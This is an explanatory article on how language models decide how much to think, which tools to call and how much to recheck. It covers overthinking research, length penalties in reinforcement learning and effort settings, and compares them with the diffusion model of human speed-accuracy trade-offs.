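# How language models decide how much effort and checking a task deserves

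## What a language model spends on a task

A large language model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time, and each piece takes computation. Many current models can also write out reasoning before they answer, search files or the web, run programs, and review their work. The amount of this extra work affects the answer's quality, its price and how long the user waits. Users and developers can limit the extra work, but the trained model mostly determines the amount itself for each request.

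Suppose a programmer pastes in a short function and writes that it returns the wrong month for some dates. The model can reply at once that the code counts months from zero, so the programmer should add one. That takes a few dozen words and a second or two. Or it can first work out which dates fail, open the file that holds the function, search for other code that uses it, and find that one caller already adds one. It then edits both places, runs the project's tests, fixes a failure and runs the tests again before it replies. This may take several minutes and many thousands of words, most of which the programmer never reads. Here the longer route avoids a bug that the quick fix would have introduced. If no other code had used the function, the extra work would only have confirmed that the quick fix was right. The model has to choose a route before it knows whether other code uses the function.

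### Tokens, thinking and tools

A language model's work on a task can be measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the process in its guide *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026). Software splits the text into tokens and maps each one to an integer from a fixed vocabulary. The model computes a probability for every token in that vocabulary, the software picks one and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. A 200-token reply therefore takes 200 passes through the model.

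Thinking is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, and its length is measured in thinking tokens. OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, hides this text from users of its programming interface but bills for it at the same rate as the visible reply. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write such text without being prompted to. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that most reasoning models have much the same structure as earlier chat models but differ in their training.

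Much of that training is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model produces many attempts at a problem, a program scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Wang and colleagues define the reward as the output of a simple deterministic function, usually a yes or no on the outcome, such as whether the final number matches the reference or the code passes its tests. This reward doesn't penalize the model for using more tokens unless the developer adds a penalty.

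A tool call is a block of output that names a tool, such as a file reader, and gives its arguments. The surrounding program executes the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. An agent is a model that makes such calls in a loop until it returns a final answer. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, for their daily work. An average request took 8.8 passes through the loop, 10.8 tool calls and 4.3 minutes. The median request needed only two tool calls, while the top one percent needed at least 113.

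### What the model chooses and what others impose

Over the course of a request, a model makes these choices:

- whether to think before it answers
- how long to think
- whether to call a tool
- whether to recheck, which means going back over something it has already concluded, either in its thinking or through an action such as a test run
- when to stop

A language model makes these choices through the same token-by-token process that produces its thinking, tool calls and reply, with no separate component to make them. Deciding to stop thinking, for instance, means producing the marker that ends the thinking. One kind of work can also replace another. For example, a model can work out in its thinking what a piece of code would print, or it can run the code.

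An effort setting is a control outside the conversation text, such as low, medium or high, that adjusts how much work a model puts into a task. The developer trains the model to behave differently at each level, and the model receives the level as an input alongside the prompt. According to *Effort*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, the setting affects tool calls and the reply as well as thinking, and is "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Anthropic says that at lower levels the model spends less time planning, exploring options, and rereading and verifying its work.

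A token cap is a different kind of control. The software cuts the text off at a set number of tokens, even if the model hasn't finished. OpenAI warns that if this happens during the thinking, the user pays for the tokens but gets no visible answer. It advises newcomers to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens. A cap also doesn't necessarily limit the total tokens used on a task. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* notes that in a loop of tool calls, each call to the model has its own cap.

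Anyone who measures how long models think has to distinguish runs where the model chose to stop from runs that were cut off. In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) ran Qwen3.5-9B, a reasoning model with openly available weights, on 1,276 hard problems with a cap of about 32,000 thinking tokens. The model reached the cap on 213 of them, and Lorup then ended its thinking and had it answer immediately. A forced answer is one a model gives when someone cuts off its thinking at a chosen point. When Lorup let those 213 runs continue to about 80,000 tokens, the model solved 32 more problems, which count as failures at the lower cap even though the model had not chosen to stop.

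Developers have been moving from token budgets towards looser guidance on how much a model should think. For its Gemini 2.5 models, Google offered a thinking budget in tokens, which Google Cloud's *Thinking* describes as a soft limit that the model may exceed. *Reasoning*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, lists such budgets as deprecated at both Anthropic and Google and replaced by effort levels.

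Current products let the model decide how much to think within a given effort level. Anthropic calls this adaptive thinking. On each request the model may think at length, briefly or not at all, and no effort level guarantees that it will think. In a loop of tool calls, the first response to a new user message typically contains most of the reasoning. OpenAI likewise says its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks, and UK AISI notes that GPT-5.6 may produce no thinking tokens on an easy prompt even at a high setting. Some models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, do not let users switch thinking off. These are mostly developers' accounts of their own products, and they do not establish how well the amount of thinking fits the task.

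### What a token count measures

Researchers usually measure effort in tokens, because tokens are easy to count and providers bill by them. One weakness of this measure is that some tokens contribute more than others. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares the same small Qwen model with thinking on and off. Thinking raised accuracy from 53.0% to 77.1% and average length from 1,943 tokens to 8,728, or about 281 extra tokens for each percentage point. That figure is an average, and some stretches of thinking may have produced nearly all of the gain. Two examples in *DoubtLess* (2026) show how much rechecks can differ in usefulness. In one, the model reaches its answer after about a thousand tokens and then repeats the same check many times. In the other, a competition mathematics problem, an algebraic check restores a root that the model had wrongly excluded.

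Comparisons between answers also mislead because hard questions tend to produce both longer answers and more errors. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sampled 25 answers per question from eight model variants on four sets of mathematics and science questions, and sorted the answers into five groups by length. The correlation between length and accuracy averaged −0.59, so longer answers were more often wrong, but this doesn't show that the extra tokens caused the errors. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) found the same negative relation on logic puzzles and attributed it mainly to puzzle difficulty. In that study, token count had essentially no correlation (−0.05) with a measure of reasoning efficiency.

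Chen and colleagues instead look at when a model's predictions settle. A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and researchers can read off at each layer what the model would predict if it stopped there. The prediction often settles in the early layers for function words such as "and", but after an equals sign it may keep changing until close to the end. They measure the share of tokens whose prediction settles only in roughly the last 15% of layers. This share had an average correlation of +0.69 with accuracy, though the correlation varied a good deal and was negative for a few combinations of model and test. Every token passes through the same layers regardless of when its prediction settles, so the measure reflects how late predictions settle, not how much arithmetic the model performs.

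Thinking may be a small part of an agent's cost. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, all output, including thinking, made up 11.2% of the cost. New input, such as files and test results, made up 29.2%, and rereading the earlier history of the session made up 59.5%. By contrast, *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that thinking makes up a median of 94.7% of the cost on benchmark questions that a model answers in one go.

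As *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) explains, an agent's software feeds the whole conversation back into the model at each turn, including the model's earlier output. Suppose a history starts empty and grows by 1,800 tokens a step, close to the average growth in the *TraceLab* sessions. After 50 steps it holds 90,000 tokens, but the model has read about 2.3 million in total. Providers store the processed history and charge roughly a tenth of the normal input price for reading it again, but there is so much of it that rereading is still the largest cost. At the median step the model read about 119,000 tokens of history and wrote 214. The price of one more check therefore depends heavily on how late in the session it comes.

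Cutting tokens can increase the cost of a task. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results raised the cost by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

An agent's spending also doesn't follow the task closely. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 real software problems. The most expensive run on a problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times the tokens of another. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, while the costlier runs contained more repeated views and edits of the same file. Human experts' estimates of difficulty predicted spending only weakly (rank correlation 0.32). Of the problems that experts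 expected to take over an hour, 11.1% used fewer tokens than the average problem expected to take under 15 minutes.

### Overthinking and underthinking

Too much and too little are best defined on a curve that plots accuracy against tokens spent. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gives one for R1-32B, an open reasoning model, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Thinking budget (tokens) | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
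|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41.4% | 48.2% | 52.5% | 54.8% | 55.6% | 54.9% | 53.1% |

Raising the budget from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens adds 6.8 points to the model's score. Going from 8,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.8, and at 16,000 the score is 2.5 points below its peak.

Underthinking means answering, or dropping a line of reasoning, when more thinking would have improved the answer. A model that stops at 2,000 tokens on this curve underthinks. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) traces the term to a 2025 paper by another Wang and colleagues, who observed models abandoning lines of reasoning too early. Underthinking can still produce long text. In that work, models used 225% more tokens in wrong answers than in correct ones and switched between lines of thought far more often.

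Overthinking is thinking that continues after it has stopped improving the answer. It wastes tokens, and where accuracy falls with more thinking, it may also lose a correct answer. Google Cloud's documentation contains a mild example. Asked to solve x² + 4x + 4 = 0, a Gemini model factors the equation and finds x = −2, then confirms this with the quadratic formula, by completing the square, and by substitution. In another sample on the same page, solving the equation takes 886 thinking tokens.

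An accuracy curve for a whole test averages over many questions, and accuracy peaks at a different point for each one. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore measured single runs in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. They cut each run's thinking at many points, generated 16 forced answers from each cut, and found the earliest point with the highest share of correct answers. Their overthinking ratio is 1 − L\*/L, where L\* is the number of thinking tokens up to that point and L is the total. Their accuracy degradation is the accuracy at that point minus the accuracy at the end. If a run of 10,000 tokens peaks at 3,000 with 80% of answers correct and ends with 72%, the ratio is 70% and the degradation is 8 percentage points.

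Across six models and four groups of tests, the ratio averaged 64.3% and the degradation 9.03 points. The degradation figure is probably somewhat too high, since the best of many noisy estimates tends to be high partly by chance. A higher ratio did not always come with greater degradation. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, 78.8% of the thinking came after the peak, but the degradation was only 1.83 points. On GPQA Diamond, 61.4% came after the peak, and the degradation was 16.98 points.

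To decide when to stop thinking, a model would need to estimate the value of continuing, which is the expected gain in answer quality weighed against the extra computation. Lorup's experiments show how hard this value is to estimate from outside. They forced Qwen3.5-9B to answer at different points in its thinking and compared those answers with its final one. On two sets of test problems, 54% and 64% of its thinking tokens came after the point from which every forced answer matched the final answer. That point can only be identified in hindsight, though, and a simple rule that stopped the model once three forced answers in a row agreed lowered its accuracy by between 2.4 and 9.2 points. Lorup also trained the model on its own shortest correct solutions, which cut its output by about a third and left accuracy almost unchanged under the 32,000-token cap. When allowed up to 80,000 thinking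 tokens, however, the trained model solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 hard problems than the original, and 15 of those 25 were in competition mathematics.

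## How people trade speed against accuracy

People also have to decide when to stop thinking and answer, and psychologists have collected data on this since the late nineteenth century. Most of their experiments use very simple choices. In a common one, a person watches a cloud of moving dots, some of which travel together to the left or right while the rest move at random, and then reports the direction. The task is harder when fewer dots move together. Watching longer makes the answer more reliable but delays it. Psychologists use the diffusion model, the standard account of such choices, to distinguish whether people answer slowly because the task is hard or because they are cautious, which response times alone cannot show.

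### The diffusion model

The model assumes that a person keeps a running total of noisy evidence, starting from zero. Evidence for the correct answer pushes the total up, and evidence for the wrong answer pushes it down. The analysis by Bogacz, Brown and colleagues in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (2006) starts from an equation for the change in the total, x, over a short time dt:

dx = v dt + s dW

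The drift rate v is the average speed at which evidence builds towards the correct answer. The second term adds random fluctuations, and s sets their size. The person gives the correct answer when the total reaches a threshold at +a, and the wrong answer when it reaches −a. A larger a means the person needs more evidence before answering.

Because of the noise, the total sometimes reaches the wrong threshold first. The time also varies between trials of the same task. Most trials end fairly soon and a few take much longer, as they do in people. Bogacz and colleagues give exact formulas for the two averages:

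error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(va/s²)

Tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows, so for easy tasks or high thresholds the decision time is close to a/v, the distance divided by the speed. Measured response time also includes time not spent deciding, such as seeing the dots and moving a finger. In the model, this adds a delay but doesn't affect accuracy.

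With the noise s set to 1 and time in arbitrary units, the formulas give these results:

| Drift rate v | Threshold a | Errors | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 27% | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12% | 3.05 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5% | 5.43 |
| 2 | 1 | 2% | 0.48 |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 reduces the error rate by 15 percentage points and adds about two units of time. The next increase adds slightly more time than that but reduces the error rate by only 7 points. In the last row, the threshold is back at 1 and the task is easier, so the drift rate is higher. The person is as cautious as in the first row but decides in about half the time. Lowering the threshold also speeds up decisions but makes them less accurate, whereas a higher drift rate makes them more accurate, so you can tell from the accuracy which one changed.

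In this basic version, wrong answers take as long on average as correct ones, but in experiments they often take longer. The psychologist Roger Ratcliff accounted for this in 1978 by letting the drift rate vary from trial to trial. Suppose the threshold is 1, and the drift rate is 2 in half the trials and 0.5 in the other half. Correct answers then take 0.67 on average and errors take 0.90, because most of the errors come from the slow, hard trials. The negative correlation between length and accuracy in language models' answers could arise in the same way.

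### How much caution pays

The formulas show what each threshold costs in time and errors, but choosing one also requires a goal. A common choice is the reward rate, the number of correct answers per unit of time. Nguyen, Josić and Kilpatrick (2018), in *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model*, define it as the probability of a correct answer divided by the sum of the mean decision time and the delay before the next trial. For the harder task above (v = 0.5, s = 1), the number of correct answers per 100 units of time is:

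| Threshold | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay of 2 | 25.0 | 27.7 | 25.0 | 20.9 | 17.5 | 12.8 |
| Delay of 10 | 5.0 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 6.8 | 6.2 |

A threshold of 0 means guessing at once. With the short delay, guessing earns as much as a threshold of 1, because the next chance comes so soon. With the long delay, most of the time is spent waiting, so a little more care adds relatively little to the total. Nguyen and colleagues derive a general formula for the best threshold, which for these values of v and s reduces to eᵃ + a = 1 + D/2, where D is the delay. The best threshold is 0.44 for a delay of 2, at which the person gets 39% of the answers wrong, and 1.50 for a delay of 10, at which the person gets 18% wrong.

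The best amount of time to spend on a task first rises with difficulty and then falls. With a delay of 2 and the best threshold for each task, a very easy task (v = 10) takes 0.03 units of time, a moderate one (v = 1) takes 0.37, and a nearly impossible one (v = 0.1) takes 0.01. Evidence on the nearly impossible task arrives too slowly to be worth waiting for, so the best policy is close to guessing. This assumes the person knows how hard the task is.

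People come fairly close to the best reward rate in simple tasks. The review *Of monkeys and men* reports that participants' decision thresholds are broadly consistent with maximizing reward rate, though some people set theirs too high, at least while the task is new to them. They may do this because they care about accuracy for its own sake. The review adds that these studies assumed a constant threshold during each trial, so a changing threshold might have done better, though perhaps only slightly. *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making* (Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed data from a task that combined information from several senses and also found that people's reward rates were near the optimum.

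### What instructions and rewards change

Experimenters can hold the difficulty of a task constant and ask people to be either fast or accurate. *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* reports an experiment in which 32 people judged the direction of moving dots. They took 650 milliseconds on average when told to be fast and 832 when told to be accurate, but their accuracy rose only from 76.2% to 78.8%.

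The effect was larger in *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, where feedback reinforced the instruction. In speed blocks, people saw a "too slow" message if they took longer than 0.8 seconds, and in accuracy blocks they saw a message after each error. Median response times were 470 to 500 milliseconds in the speed blocks, with 76–84% accuracy, and 610 to 670 milliseconds in the accuracy blocks, with 90–91% accuracy. The extra time was similar to that in the dot experiment, but accuracy rose by about ten percentage points, compared with fewer than three.

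The usual explanation is that the instruction changes the threshold. Schumacher, Schnuerch and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Validation and Comparison of Non-Stationary Cognitive Models*. Fourteen people judged whether a patch held more blue or more orange pixels. The proportions changed every 8 or 16 trials, from nearly even (50.5 to 49.5) to clearer (55 to 45), and the instruction switched between speed and accuracy every 48 trials. The researchers then estimated each person's drift rate and threshold on every trial from only the answers and response times. They did not give the software the difficulty or the instruction, which left little room for the expected result to be built into the estimates.

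The estimated drift rate followed the difficulty, and the threshold was generally higher under the accuracy instruction. One participant's threshold stayed around 1 in speed blocks and rose to between 1.5 and 2 in many accuracy blocks. Some people adjusted their threshold at nearly every switch, some seemed to miss several switches, and some changed it in no clear pattern. The effects of difficulty and instruction weren't completely separate, since the threshold also rose slightly on harder trials under the accuracy instruction.

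Instructions may change more than the threshold. In *Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff during visual perceptual learning*, the accuracy instruction raised the threshold, the drift rate and the time not spent deciding. The last two effects appeared only early in training, while the effect on the threshold persisted over several sessions. Schumacher and colleagues instead found that the drift rate was slightly higher under the speed instruction.

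*Robustly Estimating the Marginal Likelihood for Cognitive Models via Importance Sampling* (Tran, Scharth and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 19 people each made 840 decisions about moving dots. It compared four versions of a related model. The version that fitted best let both the threshold and the time not spent deciding change with the instruction. None of the four let the drift rate change, so the comparison cannot rule out that the instruction affects it.

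Estimates like these also depend on using the right model. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* accepts that people adjust their thresholds but disputes the evidence for an additional control mechanism that earlier researchers inferred from their model.

Higher stakes should also raise the threshold, because errors then matter more relative to time. But rewards can also improve speed and accuracy together. *Reward Pays the Cost of Noise Reduction in Motor and Cognitive Control* describes an eye-movement task in which 39 people could earn up to 50 pence on a trial. With the highest reward they responded slightly faster than with none (271 against 281 milliseconds), and distractors caught their gaze less often. A higher threshold alone would have slowed them down. In terms of the diffusion model, the reward must have improved the evidence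 or its processing, as if the drift rate had risen. An experiment on stakes therefore needs to measure accuracy as well as time, because people who don't slow down may still be responding to the stakes.

### Thresholds that fall with time

The diffusion model is closely related to the sequential probability ratio test, a statistical method that Abraham Wald and George Barnard developed independently during the Second World War. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and a tester wants to know which. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The tester keeps tossing until the odds reach a preset level in either direction. If that level is about 11 to 1, the tester stops once heads or tails leads by six. The odds depend only on the size of the lead, so 6 heads and no tails give the same odds as 53 heads and 47 tails.

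No other procedure with the same error rates needs fewer tosses on average. Bogacz and colleagues explain that each observation moves the logarithm of the odds up or down by a step, and that if the observations become very small and frequent, its path becomes that of the diffusion model. The diffusion model is therefore optimal in the same sense. In the first example, a threshold of 2 gave 12% errors in an average time of 3.05. If an experimenter demands an answer at exactly 3.05 on every trial, the error rate is 19%, and lowering it to 12% requires a fixed time of 5.6. A fixed time does worse because it is too long for trials where the evidence is quickly clear and too short for the rest.

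This result assumes that the tester knows the size of the bias. If the coin might also be nearly fair, a count of 53 to 47 means something quite different from 6 to 0. After 100 tosses without a clear lead, the coin probably is nearly fair, and another 100 are unlikely to settle the question. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) analyses the corresponding problem for a person who chooses between two items and incurs a constant penalty for each unit of time. If the person knows how much better one item is but not which one, the best threshold is constant. If the size of the difference is also unknown, the best threshold falls towards zero, eventually in proportion to 1/t, because a long wait without a clear favourite suggests that the items are about equally good and a wrong choice would matter little.

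Fudenberg and colleagues also prove that when the drift rate is the same on every trial, slow answers are less accurate than fast ones if the threshold falls, equally accurate if it is constant, and more accurate if it rises. But slow errors alone do not show that a threshold is falling, because a mixture of easy and hard trials also produces them.

A deadline is another reason for the threshold to fall. When time is about to run out, a person can either answer on weak evidence or not answer at all. *Spatiotemporal dynamics of random stimuli account for trial-to-trial variability* describes the falling threshold as a willingness to trade accuracy for a chance to choose before the deadline. An equivalent description keeps the threshold constant and adds an urgency signal, which grows with time and pushes the person towards an answer regardless of the evidence.

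Recordings from monkeys fit the second description. *A neural mechanism of speed-accuracy tradeoff in macaque area LIP* examines a brain area involved in eye movements, where activity builds up as the animal decides. Activity just before a choice reached the same level whether the monkeys favoured speed or accuracy, but the build-up started at a different level, and a signal that grew with time also changed. *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making*, a review of this and related work, reports that this signal rose more steeply under speed pressure.

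### Whether more thinking is worth its cost

The diffusion model applies to one kind of thinking, in which a person takes in a stream of evidence about two options. A more general theory treats each step of thinking as an action that takes time and may or may not bring enough benefit to justify it. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this theory for computer programs in their book *Do the Right Thing*. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, summarises one of the book's chapters, including that a program should not compute when the expected gain is too small to justify the time or when the result cannot make a difference.

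Suppose a program estimates that plan A is worth 10 and plan B is worth 8. A further calculation has a 25% chance of showing that B is really worth 14, and otherwise shows that it is worth 6. If B is worth 14, the program switches to B and gains 4. Otherwise it stays with A and gains nothing. The expected gain is 1, so the calculation is worthwhile only if the time it takes is worth less than 1. If the calculation could never raise the estimate for B above 9.5, it would have no value, however much more accurate it made the estimate, because the program would choose A anyway.

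Evaluating calculations one at a time can be misleading. Suppose two checks could each add up to 1.5 to the estimate for B. Neither could change the choice alone, but together they could raise B to 11. A program that values each check separately would run neither. To avoid this, it would have to consider whole sequences of calculations, and there are usually far too many. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) calls the optimal selection of computations intractable and proposes a method that learns an approximation. The method relies on the true value of a calculation lying between its value as the last step before acting and the value of knowing everything. Horvitz and Breese (1990) also point out, in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, that time spent deciding how to solve a problem is no longer available for solving it.

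Neuroscientists have proposed that the brain makes a similar calculation. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, argue that a region near the front of the brain, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, allocates mental control according to its expected value, which is the expected reward minus the downsides, including mental effort. *Understanding cingulotomy's therapeutic effect in OCD through computer models* explains that the control signal has an identity, which specifies the task, and an intensity, which specifies how much control to apply. Someone may therefore do a dull task carelessly even though they could do it well, because the improvement isn't worth the effort to them.

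Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call the general standard behind these theories resource rationality. A mind is rational in this sense if it makes the best use of its limited time and computation, even if many of its answers are wrong. In the earlier example with a delay of 2, the policy that gets 39% of answers wrong meets this standard, and a more careful policy does not.

Any judgment about whether a person or a program spends the right amount of effort depends on the penalties that the researcher assumes. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that every rule for when to stop is optimal under some penalty for time, provided that the penalty may change freely as time passes. To support such a judgment, a researcher therefore has to fix the penalties in advance or measure them separately.

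### What to expect of language models

For a language model, the number of thinking tokens takes the place of decision time. The diffusion model then suggests the following predictions:

| Change | Effect in the diffusion model | Length of thinking | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is harder | Lower drift rate | Longer | Lower |
| More caution or higher stakes | Higher threshold | Longer | Higher |
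| A deadline | Threshold falls with time | Shorter | Lower, especially for late answers |

A language model may think longer because a task is harder or because it is being more cautious, so longer thinking alone is not evidence of greater caution. To test for caution, researchers need to give the model the same questions under different instructions and check whether longer thinking comes with better answers. The predictions will probably hold only roughly, because in experiments on people, instructions and rewards sometimes changed more than the threshold.

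Language models also differ from people doing the dot task in ways that affect the predictions. In the dot task, each moment brings new evidence from the screen, and misleading evidence at one moment does not make the next moment's evidence worse. A language model that calls no tools works only from its prompt and the text it has already written. As it thinks, it writes intermediate results and plans that later steps build on. An early mistake can therefore make all the later steps wrong, while a single good idea can solve a problem that thousands of earlier tokens did not.

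More thinking can lower accuracy, as it did for R1-32B at the largest thinking budgets. The basic diffusion model cannot reproduce this drop, because raising its threshold always reduces errors as long as the drift is towards the correct answer.

Most tasks also have more than two possible answers, and psychologists have extended the theory to them with race models. Dao, Gunawan and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Inference for Evidence Accumulation Models with Regressors*, describe one in which each option has its own running total and the first to reach the threshold wins. But the best stopping rule is more complicated. *Degenerate boundaries for multiple-alternative decisions* finds that the near-optimal thresholds depend on the whole pattern of evidence across the options. Such thresholds can produce what looks like an urgency signal even though they do not change with time.

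Race models still need a list of options at the start. A request for a proof or a computer program comes with no such list, so the language model has to produce candidates before it can compare them, and researchers have no running total to measure. They can compare forced answers instead, but agreement among these shows only that the answer has stopped changing, and that answer may be wrong.

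## How training sets the amount of thinking

In the diffusion model, a person chooses a threshold that suits the rewards on offer. For a language model, reinforcement learning largely sets the equivalent of this threshold in advance. How long the model usually thinks depends on whether extra tokens raised its score in training and whether they carried a penalty.

### Why rewarding only correct answers lengthens thinking

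A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It makes attempts that score above the average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model gets six of eight long attempts right and four of eight short ones. The average reward is 0.625, so eight average attempts would earn 5 in total. The long attempts earn 6 and the short ones 4, so training shifts the model towards long attempts, even if they use ten times as many tokens as the short ones.

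The standard formula also divides each attempt's update by its length, so a long wrong answer is discouraged less per token than a short one. This favours longer answers even when the extra length doesn't help.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AdaCtrl*, give figures for a Qwen model with seven billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate a mixture of short and long solutions, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers:

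| Test | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 345 | 370 | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| MATH500 (mixed difficulty) | 806 | 3,798 | 71.0% | 73.0% |
| AIME 2024 (competition problems) | 5,553 | 16,912 | 11.3% | 18.3% |

On the competition problems, the model used three times as many tokens and solved noticeably more. On MATH500 it used nearly five times as many and gained two points. But token use fell in a version that had imitated only long solutions, from 20,767 to 18,779 on AIME 2024. Training capped each attempt at 24,000 tokens, so this version's solutions couldn't get much longer.

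### A price for each token

A length penalty changes the reward to

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − β × number of tokens

The coefficient β is the penalty per token. On R1-32B's accuracy curve for graduate-level science questions, the best budget without a penalty is 10,000 tokens. If β is 0.00001, the penalty for 2,000 tokens equals two percentage points of accuracy. Going from 6,000 to 8,000 tokens is then worthwhile because it adds 2.3 points, but going on to 10,000 is not, because it adds only 0.8. If β is three times as high, the best budget is 4,000 tokens.

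A model trained with the same length penalty on every problem can still think longer on hard ones, because extra tokens keep helping for longer there. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) reports that a penalty cut a 7B model's tokens by up to 65% on GSM8K, 37% on MATH500 and 16% on AIME 2024, the hardest of the three tests. Accuracy fell by 1.7, 2.2 and 3.3 points respectively.

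The penalty is the same for a necessary step as for a fifth repetition of the same check. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, warn that training may therefore remove steps the model needs. Their alternative penalizes only the thinking after the sentence where the final answer first appears. A 1.5B model trained this way wrote 52.8% less, and its accuracy rose by 16.3%. Some of that gain may come from finishing within the token limit, since 23% of the original model's unfinished attempts already contained the correct answer.

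Shorter thinking isn't necessarily more efficient thinking. As Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) point out, it may only show that the model stopped sooner.

A fixed length penalty also gives every user the same compromise between accuracy and length. L1, a 2025 method by Aggarwal and Welleck, instead trains a model to follow a target length given in the prompt. Without such training, an instruction can have little effect. When Huang and colleagues told an existing reasoning model to stay within 500 tokens, its average output on AIME 2024 fell only from 19,023 tokens to 18,026. But a token target requires the user to guess how much thinking a problem needs. With most newer methods, the user sets a level of effort and the model determines the length.

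### DeepSeek's effort number

DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese AI lab, describes such a recipe for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which it put into service in September 2026. The system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the conversation, states an effort number from 1 to 100. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times at each of a limited set of effort levels. The reward for each attempt includes this deduction:

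deduction = min(C, k(b) × ℓ/L)

k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − b₀)/τ)

Here ℓ is the number of thinking tokens, L is a reference length, b is the requested effort, b₀ is the lowest effort used in training, and C is the maximum deduction. The penalty coefficient is k₀ at the lowest effort and falls by a factor of about 2.7 each time the effort rises by τ.

For example, take b₀ = 25, k₀ = 0.5, L = 10,000 and τ = 50. At effort 25, every 1,000 tokens reduce the reward by 0.05, equivalent to five percentage points of accuracy. At effort 100, they reduce it by the equivalent of 1.1 points. A correct answer that takes 4,000 tokens therefore earns a reward of 0.80 at effort 25 and 0.96 at effort 100. A correct answer that takes 8,000 tokens earns 0.60 and 0.91, respectively.

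DeepSeek compares rewards only among attempts at the same problem and effort level. The shorter answer earns a higher reward at both levels, but the difference is much smaller at effort 100, where a small gain in accuracy can outweigh the penalty for extra tokens. If the algorithm compared all four attempts together, the 8,000-token answer at effort 100 would rank above the 4,000-token answer at effort 25 simply because the penalty per token is smaller at effort 100.

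### Why the preferred length rises in a straight line

DeepSeek motivates the exponential formula with a short derivation. Let p(ℓ) be the chance of solving a problem after ℓ thinking tokens. Below the cap, the length with the highest expected reward maximizes p(ℓ) − k(b)ℓ/L. At that length, the benefit of one more token equals its price:

p′(ℓ) = k(b)/L

DeepSeek then assumes that the benefit of a token also falls exponentially, so that p′(ℓ) = a × exp(−ℓ/s). A large s means that thinking stays useful for longer. Setting this equal to the price and taking logarithms gives the preferred length:

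ℓ\* = s × ln(aL/k₀) + (s/τ) × (b − b₀)

Effort appears only in the last term, so each extra point of effort adds the same number of tokens, s/τ.

Consider a problem that the model solves 40% of the time without thinking and up to 90% of the time with unlimited thinking. Let the benefit start at ten points per 1,000 tokens (a = 0.0001) and fall with s = 5,000. With the prices above, the results are:

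| Effort | Price of 1,000 tokens | Preferred length | Chance of solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5.0 points | 3,466 | 65% |
| 50 | 3.0 points | 5,966 | 75% |
| 75 | 1.8 points | 8,466 | 81% |
| 100 | 1.1 points | 10,966 | 84% |

Each step of 25 adds 2,500 tokens but improves accuracy less than the step before. If the token penalty instead fell in a straight line from 5.0 to 1.1 points, the three steps would add about 1,500, 2,150 and 3,850 tokens, so a step would add many more tokens in the upper part of the scale than in the lower part.

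The formula also implies that some problems deserve no thinking. If the benefit of thinking starts at only two points per 1,000 tokens, the penalty for using tokens exceeds it at every effort level below about 71, and the best policy is to answer at once. In the diffusion model, this is also the best policy for nearly impossible tasks.

DeepSeek calls the derivation a local approximation and doesn't claim measured lengths must follow a straight line. The effort number may change how the model approaches a problem as well as how long it thinks. Attempts vary at random, agents take different numbers of turns, and centring rewards within each effort level changes the strength of the training signal.

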